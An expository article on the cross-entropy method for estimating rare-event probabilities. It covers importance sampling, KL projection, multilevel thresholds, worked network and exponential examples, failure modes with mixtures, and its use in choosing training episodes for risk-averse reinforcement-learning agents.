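# The cross-entropy method for rare events and its use in training reinforcement-learning agents on their worst outcomes

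## Why are rare failures hard to sample?

The cross-entropy method is a simulation technique for events so rare that an ordinary simulation almost never produces them. Over several rounds, it shifts the random conditions of the simulation until the event happens often. It then weights the results to correct for the shift and estimate the event's probability under the real conditions. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, trace it to an algorithm that the operations researcher Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997 for rare events in random networks. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use the method to train reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that improve their behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. They use it to choose the training episodes, each a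 complete attempt at the task, so that the agent meets dangerous conditions often enough to learn from them.

### The cost of plain simulation

Take an agent that fails, on average, once in 100,000 episodes, so that its failure probability is p = 10⁻⁵. A single user might never notice. But Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that with a billion people running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen many times. Somebody therefore has to put a number on p, and the obvious way is to run N episodes and count. This is crude Monte Carlo:

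p̂ = (number of failures) / N

The estimate is right on average. How far a single estimate strays from p follows in three steps, which Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, set out in full. Score each episode 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not; a score of this kind has variance p(1−p). The average of N independent scores has variance p(1−p)/N. Take the square root to get the standard deviation, and divide by p to express it as a share of the thing being estimated:

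relative error = √(p(1−p)/N) / p = √((1−p)/(Np))

The error is divided by p because even a useless estimate can have a tiny absolute error. When p is 0.00001, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.00001, but an analyst can't tell from it that the agent ever fails. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that with crude Monte Carlo, zero is the most likely estimate for tiny p unless N is huge.

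At p = 10⁻⁵, a run of 10,000 episodes shows no failure at all about 90% of the time. A run of 100,000 contains one failure on average, still comes up empty in 37% of cases, and has a relative error of 100%. Ten million episodes bring the error down to 10%. For 1%, set the formula equal to 0.01 and solve for N:

N = (1−p) / (p × 0.01²) ≈ 1 / (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴) = 10⁹

At one simulated episode per second, a billion episodes take about 32 years. Faster simulators and parallel machines shorten this time, but each tenfold fall in p still multiplies the number of episodes needed by ten.

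Even much less extreme failure rates take many trials to estimate. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a baseline failure rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the Go2 robot, or one failure in roughly 2,800 trials. Collecting 100 failures would take about 280,000 trials, and the resulting estimate would still have a relative error of about 10%.

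One advantage of crude Monte Carlo, as Beck and Zuev stress, is that its accuracy depends only on p and N. It doesn't change with the number of unrelated causes of failure or the number of random inputs to the simulation. The faster methods give up some of this robustness.

### Sampling from a changed distribution

Most of the billion episodes are wasted on conditions in which nothing goes wrong. In importance sampling, the analyst instead draws episodes from a changed distribution, under which failures are common, and multiplies each result by a correction factor called the importance weight.

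Write x for everything random in an episode, φ0 for the parameters of the real distribution, φ for the parameters of the distribution actually sampled, and f(x; φ0) and f(x; φ) for the two probability densities. Then

w(x) = f(x; φ0) / f(x; φ)

p̂ = (1/N) × the sum of w(x) over the episodes that fail

On average this gives exactly p, because an episode that the changed distribution produces ten times as often as the original gets a weight of one tenth.

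Suppose the agent drives a car, one episode in 1,000 takes place on ice, and the agent crashes in 1% of the icy episodes and never on a dry road. The failure probability is again 10⁻⁵. If we simulate ice in half of all episodes instead, each icy episode has the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each dry one 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In 100,000 episodes, about 50,000 are icy and about 500 of those end in a crash, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 100,000 = 10⁻⁵, which matches the true probability. The relative error is about 4.5%, compared with 100% for crude Monte Carlo with the same number of episodes. Reducing the error to 1% takes about two million episodes instead of a billion.

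Similar reductions in sample size also occur outside invented cases. De Boer and colleagues estimated the probability that the shortest path through a small network with five random link lengths exceeds a given limit. Crude Monte Carlo with 10⁸ samples gave 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Importance sampling with parameters chosen by the cross-entropy method gave 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with the same relative error from 10⁵ samples.

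Any failure that is possible under φ0 must also be possible under the sampling distribution φ. If half of the car's crashes happen on dry roads but the analyst simulates only icy roads, the estimate settles at half the true value. Running more episodes does not correct the error, and the analyst cannot detect it from the data.

Barely meeting the condition is hardly better than failing it. If the sampler makes only one episode in 10,000 dry, each dry episode has a weight of 9,990. A run of 100,000 episodes contains about ten dry ones, which will almost certainly include no crash, so the estimate is again half the true value. In the very rare run that does include a dry crash, that one episode adds about 0.1 to the estimate, some ten thousand times the true probability. The average over all possible runs is still correct, but that doesn't help someone who has only one run. Yang and colleagues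 call this problem under-coverage. Owen (2018) notes in the lecture series *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also produce an estimate with infinite variance.

### Two measures of a sampling distribution

Since a few enormous weights can ruin an estimate, practitioners look at how evenly the weights are spread. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

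ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size (ESS) is usually interpreted as the number of samples from the real distribution that would give as much information as the N weighted samples. With 1,000 equal weights, the ESS is 1,000. If one weight is much larger than the other 999 combined, the ESS is close to 1 because a single episode determines the result.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces this formula to a 1992 technical report by Kong and, after re-examining its derivation, finds it a loose approximation at best. Its value always lies between 1 and N, so it cannot show that the variance is infinite or that importance sampling has done better than direct sampling. The formula also ignores the quantity being estimated, so an effective sample size means little unless one knows which samples went into it. In the icy-road example, the formula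 gives about 50,100 for all 100,000 episodes, which suggests that changing the distribution wasted half the effort. Yet the changed distribution is 500 times more efficient than the real one for estimating the crash probability. For the 500 crashes alone, the formula gives 500, and 1/√500 is the 4.5% error found above.

The other measure compares whole distributions. A best possible sampling distribution exists: the real one restricted to failures, with density g*(x) = f(x; φ0)/p where the agent fails and zero elsewhere. Every sampled episode then fails, every weight equals p, and one episode gives the exact answer. Nobody can write g* down without already knowing p, but it can serve as a target, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a candidate lies from it. For two densities g and h,

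D(g, h) = ∫ g(x) ln( g(x) / h(x) ) dx

D(g, h) is the average, over samples drawn from g, of the logarithm of how many times denser each sample is under g than under h. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and infinite when h rules out something that g produces with positive probability, which violates the coverage condition. It is not strictly a distance, since D(g, h) and D(h, g) generally differ.

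In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that in a fairly general setting accurate estimation takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the divergence of the sampling distribution from the target. In the first version of the car example, with crashes on ice only, each crash is 100,000 times denser under g* than under the real distribution, so D = ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 and exp(D) = 100,000. With ice in half of the episodes, the density ratio falls to 200, D to 5.3, and exp(D) to 200. Estimates start to be usable at roughly these sample sizes. Reaching 1% precision takes more samples, but the ratio between 100,000 and 200 is the same factor of 500.

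Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) refine this result in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. The exact threshold depends on both the average of the logarithm of the density ratio and its spread around that average. For crude Monte Carlo, N must grow faster than 1/p as the event becomes rarer, or the estimate's relative error will not shrink to zero. They also show that if a sampling distribution's divergence from g* is no larger than the real distribution's, it gives the event at least as much probability as the real one does. This gives some justification for the cross-entropy method, which searches a family of convenient distributions for the one with the smallest divergence from g*.

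### Returns, contexts and the worst episodes

So far the agent has been fixed, but in training it changes. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state of the world. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The return R is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, often with later rewards discounted. Policy gradient methods run a batch of episodes, estimate how a small change in θ would affect the average return, and move θ in the direction that raises that average, so that actions that led to high returns become more probable.

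The context C is the set of conditions in an episode that the trainer can set and the agent does not choose, such as ice on the road. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of a company that collects driving data evenly over 24 hours. Traffic depends on the hour, so a trainer worried about accidents could collect more data at the dangerous hours. The trainer can correct for this change in sampling with an importance weight for each episode, which is the probability of its context under φ0 divided by the probability under φ. Given the context, the policy and the physics of the road are the same under both distributions, so they cancel out of the ratio and the trainer doesn't need a formula for how traffic behaves.

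In papers on estimation, the rare event is mostly a score above a threshold, such as a delay that is too long, while in papers on training it is a return below a threshold, because a low return is the bad outcome. This difference can confuse a reader who moves between the two literatures.

"Below one" needs a definition of how low. The α-quantile of the returns, q_α, is the smallest value x for which at least a share α of episodes have a return of x or less. The conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the mean return in that worst share:

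CVaR_α(R) = E[ R | R ≤ q_α ]

The measure has long been in use in finance, as Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, note. The share α is the risk level, and according to Greenberg and colleagues it often lies between 1% and 5%. Two invented policies show what the measure picks up:

| | Returns | Mean | 5% quantile | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20 in 95% of episodes, −100 in 4%, −500 in 1% | 10 | −100 | −180 |
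| Policy B | 11 in half of episodes, 9 in the other half | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Training on the mean cannot tell these policies apart. For policy A the CVaR is (4 × −100 + 1 × −500)/5 = −180, well below the quantile, because the quantile only marks where the worst 5% begins and takes no account of how bad things get beyond it. (The formula matches "the worst α share" exactly when returns vary continuously, as Tamar and colleagues assume. With a few discrete values it can take in too many episodes: at α = 3% it would still average over policy A's worst 5%.)

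CVaR at 5% is a much coarser measure than a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. If an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes and every failure falls within its worst 5%, failures make up only one in 5,000 of those worst episodes. The agent can therefore have a good CVaR at that level even though nobody has measured its failure rate. Sampling is also less difficult at α = 5%, but a training method that learns only from the worst episodes still discards 95 of every 100 it runs.

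### Three tasks under one name

Researchers apply the name "cross-entropy method" to three different tasks, and a formula that is correct for one can be wrong for another.

The original task is to estimate the probability of a rare event. The real distribution φ0 is set by the world, and the estimate requires the weights. The sampling distribution is only a means to that estimate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) still describes the method as adaptive importance sampling that works through a series of increasingly rare failure regions.

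Searching for an optimum uses almost the same procedure. De Boer and colleagues illustrate it with a hidden string of ten binary digits and a device that reports how many digits of a guess are correct. They sample 50 guesses, keep the best tenth, shift the sampling probabilities towards those, and repeat. In their run, the probabilities matched the hidden string after three rounds. The starting distribution is arbitrary here, so the search doesn't need weights to correct for moving away from it. The search can also succeed by collapsing the distribution onto a single answer, whereas an estimator that did this would miss most of the ways the event can happen. Some earlier work in reinforcement learning used the method as an optimiser.

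Greenberg and colleagues use the cross-entropy method only to choose training episodes, and improve the policy with a policy gradient. The environment determines the true distribution of contexts, so the sampled episodes again need importance weights. The sampler also has to adapt as the agent learns, because conditions that are dangerous for a novice driver may be harmless to the same agent a thousand updates later. Training produces a policy, whose failure probability still has to be estimated.

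## How does the cross-entropy method estimate a rare event?

Importance sampling requires choosing a distribution to replace the real one. The choice was obvious for the icy road, but it usually isn't for a factory with fifty random service times. Rubinstein's 1997 algorithm used simulation to choose among distributions of the same type as the real one, such as exponential distributions with different means. It searched for the parameters that gave the estimate the smallest variance. This search can be hard because the variance may have several local minima, and there is usually no formula for the lowest one. In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Combinatorial and Continuous Optimization* (1999), Rubinstein minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, for which the best parameters often have a simple formula.

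### From the perfect distribution to a usable one

Let S(x) be the score of a sample x, and let the rare event be a score of at least γ. The best possible sampling distribution, introduced in the previous section, is the zero-variance density g*, which is the real distribution restricted to the event. Its formula contains the unknown p, so the cross-entropy method approximates g* with the member f(x; φ) of a convenient family that has the smallest divergence D(g*, f(·; φ)). This is called projecting g* onto the family.

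It may seem that p has to be known for this step too, but it drops out. Split the logarithm in the definition of D:

D(g*, f(·; φ)) = ∫ g*(x) ln g*(x) dx − ∫ g*(x) ln f(x; φ) dx

The first integral does not depend on φ, so the smallest D belongs to the φ that makes the second integral largest. (In information theory, "cross-entropy" strictly means minus that second integral. Minimising it gives the same φ as minimising D.) Where the event happens, g*(x) equals f(x; φ0)/p, and elsewhere it is 0. Insert this, and write 1{S(X) ≥ γ} for a factor that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't:

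∫ g*(x) ln f(x; φ) dx = (1/p) × E[ 1{S(X) ≥ γ} ln f(X; φ) ], with X drawn from f(x; φ0)

The factor 1/p scales the result for every candidate φ equally, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The analyst can therefore find the best approximation to g* without knowing p.

What remains is an ordinary average, and samples can estimate it. They needn't come from the real distribution. If x₁, …, x_N come from some other member of the family, with parameters φ′, importance weights correct for the difference. The task is then to choose φ so as to maximise

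Σ 1{S(xᵢ) ≥ γ} w(xᵢ) ln f(xᵢ; φ), where w(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ; φ0) / f(xᵢ; φ′)

The cross-entropy method fits a distribution by weighted maximum likelihood. Standard maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Here, the indicator restricts the fit to the samples that reached the event, and the weights determine how much each of those samples counts.

D(g*, f) is infinite for any f that violates the coverage condition, so an exact projection always meets the condition if some member of the family does. A projection estimated from a finite batch may violate it, because it is fitted only to the failures in that batch.

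### Why the update is a weighted average

Take a single exponential variable with mean φ. Its density is (1/φ)e^(−x/φ), so ln f(x; φ) = −ln φ − x/φ, and the derivative with respect to φ is (x − φ)/φ². At the maximum, the weighted sum of these derivatives over the samples that reached the event is zero:

Σ w(xᵢ)(xᵢ − φ) = 0, and therefore φ = Σ w(xᵢ)xᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

The new mean is simply the weighted average of the event samples. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, show that the same thing happens in every exponential family. This is a broad class of distributions whose densities have the form

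f(x; η) = c(η) h(x) exp(η · t(x))

Here η stands for the parameters, t(x) for one or more numbers that summarise the sample, and c(η) for the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The derivative of ln f with respect to η is t(x) minus the average of t under η. Setting the weighted sum to zero gives

average of t under the new distribution = Σ w(xᵢ)t(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ)

For exponential and Poisson variables, t(x) is x. For a normal distribution it consists of x and x², so the update sets the new mean and variance to the weighted mean and variance of the event samples. For a variable with a few possible values, the new probability of each value is its weighted share among the event samples. If half of all crashes happen on ice, the update sets the probability of ice to one half, even though only one real episode in 1,000 is icy.

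Minimising the variance gives no such formula, even for these families. *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities Using Cross-Entropy* (Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein, 2002) compares the two criteria. Both can be described using samples from the real distribution that reach the event, and the weight each sample would have under a candidate φ. The φ with the lowest average weight gives the smallest variance, and the φ with the lowest average logarithm of the weight gives the smallest divergence. An occasional huge weight raises the average logarithm much less than it raises the average weight. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein argue that the two answers should nevertheless approach each other as the event becomes rarer, but they support this with a heuristic argument and an example, not a general proof.

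### Raising the threshold in steps

The update works only if the batch contains some event samples. With p = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 samples from the real distribution, 99% of batches contain none, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The multilevel algorithm avoids this by starting with an easier event. Before it begins, the analyst chooses a batch size N, an elite fraction ρ, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, and a size N₁ for the final sample. Each round t then goes as follows, starting from the real parameters φ0:

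1. Draw N samples from f(x; φ_{t−1}) and compute their scores.
2. Set a temporary threshold γ_t at the lowest score among the top ρ share. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, this is the 100th-highest score. If it exceeds the true threshold γ, use γ instead.
3. Compute φ_t from the samples that score at least γ_t, using the weights w(x) = f(x; φ0) / f(x; φ_{t−1}).
4. If γ_t is still below γ, go back to step 1 for another round.
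5. Otherwise draw N₁ fresh samples from the last distribution, f(x; φ_T), and estimate

p̂ = (1/N₁) Σ 1{S(xᵢ) ≥ γ} f(xᵢ; φ0) / f(xᵢ; φ_T)

The weights in step 3 compare each round's distribution with the real one, φ0, rather than with the previous round's. Each φ_t is therefore meant to approximate the real distribution restricted to scores of at least γ_t. Comparing only neighbouring rounds would instead approximate the event under a distribution other than the real one.

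The final sample has to be fresh because the earlier samples determined φ_T, and reusing them would let the same random draws affect both the sampling distribution and the estimate. With new samples, the estimate is correct on average for any φ_T that satisfies the coverage condition, though a poor φ_T increases its variance. The earlier rounds only have to find a reasonable φ_T, so they can be much smaller than the last one. Kroese and colleagues suggest typical sizes of N = 1,000 for each earlier round and N₁ = 100,000 for the last.

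### A case with an exact answer

Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein work through an example that can be solved without simulation, which makes it a good test of the method. The simplest version has one exponential variable with mean 1. The rare event is that this variable is at least 10, which has probability p = e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

The best exponential stand-in for g* has the mean that the variable has when the event happens. An exponential variable has no memory: once it has reached 10, the expected remainder is still 1. The cross-entropy choice is therefore a mean of 10 + 1 = 11. Minimising the variance instead gives

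φ = 1 / (1 + 1/10 − √(1 + 1/10²)) ≈ 10.5

For any sampling mean φ, the number of samples needed for a relative error of 1% is 10,000 times

φ² e^(10/φ) / (2φ − 1) − 1

| Sampling mean | Samples that reach 10 | Samples needed for 1% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.0045% | about 220,000,000 |
| 10.5 (smallest variance) | 39% | about 132,900 |
| 11 (cross-entropy) | 40% | about 133,000 |

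In this case, cross-entropy requires about 0.1% more samples than minimum variance, and both reduce the number crude Monte Carlo requires by a factor of more than 1,600. The relative difference between the two means also shrinks as the event becomes rarer. The means are 2 and 1.71 for a threshold of 1, and 101 and 100.5 for a threshold of 100. Doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 multiplies the number of samples required by crude Monte Carlo by about 22,000, but only doubles the number required by cross-entropy, to about 269,000.

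Even the best exponential distribution is far from g*. About 60% of its samples fall below 10 and contribute nothing to the estimate, and those above 10 have unequal weights. But the weight decreases as the variable increases, so no sample above 10 can have a weight greater than about 0.0012, the weight at the threshold. This rules out the rare samples with very large weights that made the estimate unreliable when the driving simulator almost never produced a dry road.

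The multilevel algorithm reaches the mean of 11 in three rounds if ρ = 0.1 and the batches are large enough for sampling noise to be negligible. One tenth of the values from the real distribution exceed 2.30, so the first temporary threshold is 2.30 and the new mean is 3.30. One tenth of the values from the distribution with mean 3.30 exceed 7.60, so the next mean is 8.60. In the third round, more than a tenth of the values exceed 10, so the algorithm uses the true threshold of 10 and reaches a mean of 11.

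### Simulated networks

Real applications have no exact answer to compare with. The small network of de Boer and colleagues, in which the event is a shortest path of length 2 or more, shows the algorithm on a problem with several random inputs. The five links have exponential lengths, with means between 0.1 and 0.4. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the algorithm needed five rounds:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
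|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary threshold | – | 0.58 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| Mean of link 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.22 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Mean of link 2 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.42 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Mean of link 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Mean of link 4 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Mean of link 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The last column estimates the average length of each link when the shortest path is at least 2. Under that condition, link 1 is nearly seven times its normal length, while link 3 is hardly longer than usual. A long link 3 evidently has little to do with a long shortest path, so the algorithm mostly keeps link 3's original sampling distribution, and the user doesn't have to specify which links matter.

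The final 100,000 samples, which gave the estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵, took about three seconds on a 500 MHz computer. Crude Monte Carlo reached the same relative error with 10⁸ samples in roughly 6,350 seconds, about 2,000 times as long. Kroese and Rubinstein report the same comparison in *The Cross-Entropy Method*, but with 1,875 seconds for crude Monte Carlo, or 625 times as long. Sample counts are a more reliable comparison because computing time depends on the implementation. The cross-entropy method used 105,000 samples, including the five preliminary rounds, or about 950 times fewer than crude Monte Carlo. De Boer and colleagues also report a shorter crude run of 10⁷ samples with a relative error of 0.165, but the standard formula gives only 0.08 to 0.09 for a run of that size, so the longer run is the better benchmark.

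Kroese and colleagues apply the algorithm to a project with ten activities, each lasting one unit of time on average. Some activities can start only after others have finished, and the rare event is a total duration of more than 20 units. The final mean durations show where such delays come from. The mean for activity 3, which lies on three of the five paths through the project, rises from 1 to 3.7. The mean for activity 8, which lies only on a short path of two activities, rises to just 1.2. A million final samples gave an estimate of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 2%. A typical crude Monte Carlo run of the same size produced three delays, which gives an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 60%.

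Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein test the method on a much harder problem, a simulated factory where ten jobs pass through five machines in a fixed order, so the algorithm has to fit 50 mean service times. They gave crude Monte Carlo and the cross-entropy method the same computing time and repeated every run 100 times. For a completion time of at least 1,250 units, crude Monte Carlo never produced the event, while the cross-entropy method estimated its probability at 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, with a margin of about 36% either way. For at least 2,500 units, the cross-entropy estimate was 3.0 × 10⁻²⁷, with a margin of ±2.9 × 10⁻²⁷. The true probability is at least 6.9 × 10⁻²⁸, so the estimate is plausible, but with a margin nearly as large as the estimate itself, it indicates little more than an order of magnitude.

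### Fitting without intermediate thresholds

The intermediate thresholds are needed only because samples from g* are hard to get. Markov chain Monte Carlo can sometimes provide approximate samples without requiring the value of p. It starts from one sample in which the event happens and randomly changes one part at a time, making sure the event still happens after each change. For the ten-activity project, the chain redraws one duration at a time. The new value comes from the ordinary exponential distribution, but if the other durations don't already make the project late, it must be long enough to do so.

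Samples from g* need no weights or thresholds, so a single ordinary maximum-likelihood fit gives φ. Kroese and colleagues compare the two methods on 80 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 10% chance of "yes", where the event is getting at least 48 "yes" values. The true probability is about 8.10 × 10⁻²⁸. The multilevel algorithm used 50,000 preliminary draws and led to a typical estimate of 3 × 10⁻²⁸, while the Markov chain used 10,000 and led to 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸. The reported relative error for the multilevel run was 30%, although its estimate was more than 60% too low. Kroese and colleagues say larger batches would have improved it considerably. The Markov chain requires an explicit formula for the score S, whereas the multilevel algorithm can treat the simulator as a black box.

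### When the algorithm is certain to arrive

The temporary threshold does not always reach the true one. In the exponential example with ρ = 0.5, the first threshold is the median, 0.69, and the new mean is 1.69. The next two medians are 1.17 and 1.51. The steps keep getting smaller, and the threshold never passes 2.26. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein derive the exact condition for reaching the true threshold in this example, which is that ρ must not exceed e^(−10/11), or about 0.40.

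That is easy to satisfy, but the limit becomes stricter when the event requires several things to go wrong together. Their general version of the example has n independent exponential variables, and the event is that even the smallest of them reaches the threshold γ. With a mean of 1 for each, the condition is

ρ ≤ exp(−nγ / (γ + 1))

With five variables and a threshold of 2, the event has the same probability as before, e⁻¹⁰. But the algorithm now reaches that threshold only if ρ is below 0.036. With the usual choice of 0.1, it gets stuck at a temporary threshold of about 0.85.

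In practice, nobody knows the right elite fraction ρ beforehand, so Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein let the algorithm adjust it. Whenever the temporary threshold fails to rise by a chosen minimum, the algorithm looks for a smaller ρ that would raise the threshold enough. If even the highest score in the batch is too low, it enlarges the batch by a fixed factor and samples again.

With probability one, this adaptive version reaches the true threshold after a finite number of rounds and then solves the sample version of the cross-entropy problem. The proof applies to static models, which have a fixed, finite number of random inputs, and it requires the event to have a positive probability under every parameter value the algorithm may choose. Exponential service times meet this requirement because any delay is possible under any mean.

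The parameters also approach the ideal ones as the batches grow if three more conditions hold: the logarithm of the density varies continuously with φ, the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded, and a single function with a finite average bounds the absolute value of the logarithm for all allowed parameters. Homem-de-Mello's *A Study on the Cross-Entropy Method for Rare-Event Probability Estimation* later developed a version that does not assume a specific family of distributions.

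These theorems concern the search for φ and do not bound the number of samples that the final estimate needs. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein note that this number can be very large even with the ideal parameters. They suggest treating a sharp fall in ρ or a sharp rise in the batch size as a sign that the problem is too hard for the available computing resources.

### Searching for the best outcome

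The same procedure can search for the highest possible score. Suppose the inputs are independent, each can take finitely many values, and one combination scores higher than all others. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein prove that if γ equals this highest score, the cross-entropy solution is the distribution that produces that combination every time. An algorithm that approaches this distribution has therefore found the best combination, and the probability of the event no longer matters.

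The optimising version, like the search for the hidden string in the previous section, uses no weights. In each round it fits the next distribution to the elite samples by plain maximum likelihood. For a yes-or-no variable, the new probability of "yes" is the share of elite samples with a "yes". The optimising version has no true threshold to reach, so it stops when the temporary threshold has stayed the same for several rounds, for instance five.

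Without the weights, nothing keeps the sampling distribution close to the real one. In the exponential example with ρ = 0.1, the unweighted mean would grow by a factor of 3.3 in every round and never settle, since an exponential variable has no maximum. When a problem does have a best answer, the usual danger is that the distribution narrows too soon. Once the probability of "yes" has reached 0 or 1, it normally stays there, even if the elite samples agreed by chance. De Boer and colleagues therefore recommend mixing the newly fitted parameters with the previous ones. They got the best results when the new parameters made up 40% to 90% of the mixture.

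Kroese and Rubinstein illustrate this with a network of 400 nodes, which the algorithm must divide into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. They constructed the network so that they knew the best division in advance, and the algorithm found it among 2³⁹⁹ possibilities in 22 rounds of 1,000 samples. An artificial network with a clear best division may be easier than a typical one, though. *On the performance of the cross-entropy method* (Hu and Hu, 2009) studies the optimiser's convergence by relating it to stochastic approximation, a family of methods that improve an estimate through many small noisy steps.

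Mannor, Rubinstein and Gat (2003) applied the optimiser to reinforcement learning in *The Cross Entropy method for Fast Policy Search*. Their basic policy is a table of the probability of each action in each state. The algorithm, which uses no gradients, runs a batch of episodes, ranks them by return, and keeps the best few per cent. The new probability of an action in a state is the fraction of kept episodes visiting that state that took the action there.

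Ranking whole episodes wastes information. An agent may wander at the start of a maze and then take a perfect route from the middle to the exit, but if the episode ranks badly, those good moves are ignored. Mannor and colleagues therefore scored each state by the reward collected from there onwards and gave each state its own threshold, which made learning much faster.

One test used a 20 × 20 maze in which an allowed move succeeded 95% of the time and trying to walk into a wall was penalized about 50 times as heavily as an ordinary step. With 1,000 episodes per round and an elite fraction of 3%, the algorithm found the optimal policy in five to ten rounds, which took less than a minute.

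When there are too many states for a table to be practical, a few parameters can describe the policy instead, and the cross-entropy method samples those parameters. Mannor and colleagues did this for a shop deciding how much of seven products to reorder, using one stock threshold for each product. Over ten runs, the average cost was within about 0.1% of the cost of the best threshold policy, which they had found by a much slower search.

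Demand was random, so a poor policy could score well by luck, and an algorithm that keeps only the highest scores is especially prone to pick such policies. Mannor and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging each policy's cost over ten cycles, each running from one moment of zero stock to the next.

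## When does the cross-entropy estimate go wrong?

Even when the sampling distribution covers the event, a single run can produce an estimate that is far off, with a standard error that doesn't indicate the problem.

### A missed failure region

Let X be a standard normal variable and let the event be |X| ≥ 4. Each tail has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, so p = 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose an analyst samples from N(4, 1), the normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1. Its density is positive everywhere, so it meets the coverage condition. The importance weight is

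w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x−4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x)

Half of the samples are at least 4, and none of these has a weight above e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003. A sample of −4 or less occurs about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ draws. A run of 100,000 samples therefore misses the left tail and gives an estimate near 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 0.7%. The effective sample size, about 18,000 for the samples that reached the event, doesn't reveal the problem either.

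The true variance depends on the average of w² over the event, which splits into two parts:

right tail: e¹⁶ × P(X ≥ 8) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁹

left tail: e¹⁶ × P(X ≤ 0) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁶

The left tail makes the variance about 70 billion times that of crude Monte Carlo. If one of the 100,000 samples did land there, its weight would be at least e²⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰, and the estimated probability would exceed 260,000.

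With the variance fixed at 1, an exact cross-entropy update sets the new mean to the average of X over the event, which is 0 by symmetry. The algorithm would therefore keep the real distribution and never choose N(4, 1), and with ρ = 0.1 the temporary threshold would stay at 1.64. The one-sided sampler arises because a finite batch can miss one side of the event by chance.

*An Explicit Cross Entropy Scheme for Mixtures* (Wang and Zhou, 2013) reports this problem for a less extreme event, X ≥ 2 or X ≤ −2.5, which has probability 0.0290. The best single normal distribution with variance 1 has a mean of 1.26. In a batch of 20,000 samples from it, fewer than two on average are −2.5 or less, and about 18% of batches contain none. After such a batch, the update averages only samples that are 2 or more, and the mean rises to 2.37. With that mean, only one sample in 1.8 million is −2.5 or less,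 so later batches are very unlikely to correct the mistake.

Wang and Zhou's bad runs ended at exactly this mean. One of them, with a million final samples, gave an estimate of 0.0227 with a 95% margin of 0.0001. Its apparent variance was 23.6 times smaller than that of crude Monte Carlo, so it looked better than a run that had found both regions, where the variance was 13.9 times smaller. In another run, a few samples landed on the left, and the estimate rose to 0.0551 with a variance about 20,000 times that of crude Monte Carlo.

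Repeating the whole procedure and comparing the estimates is a weak check. With two equal tails, some runs would settle on the right tail and others on the left, but all would give the same estimate, half of p. Comparing the fitted means would reveal the problem, because they would be +4 in some runs and −4 in others.

### Fitting several distributions at once

The usual remedy is a mixture, which draws each sample from one of several distributions. Estimating the probability that |X| ≥ 4 with a relative error of 1% takes about 45,000 samples with an equal mixture of N(4, 1) and N(−4, 1), compared with 158 million with crude Monte Carlo. A single wide normal distribution also works here. If the update fits the variance as well as the mean, the result is N(0, 17.9), which needs about 175,000 samples.

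A mixture has no one-step update, because nobody knows which component each event sample should count towards. The expectation-maximisation algorithm splits each sample among the components. If component j has density f_j and share a_j of the mixture, its claim on a sample is

r_j(x) = a_j f_j(x) / Σ_k a_k f_k(x)

The new mean of component j is the weighted average of the event samples, with weights w(x)r_j(x), and its new share of the mixture is its fraction of the total weight.

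When two components start in the same place, every sample counts equally toward both, and they never separate. Wang and Zhou started theirs at 0 and −0.1, and in the bad runs the two merged. They fixed this by raising a separate threshold for each region and keeping the components' shares equal until both had reached their regions. This took four rounds and gave 0.0290, the true value. But the user has to know in advance how many regions there are and roughly where they are, and has to run extra rounds.

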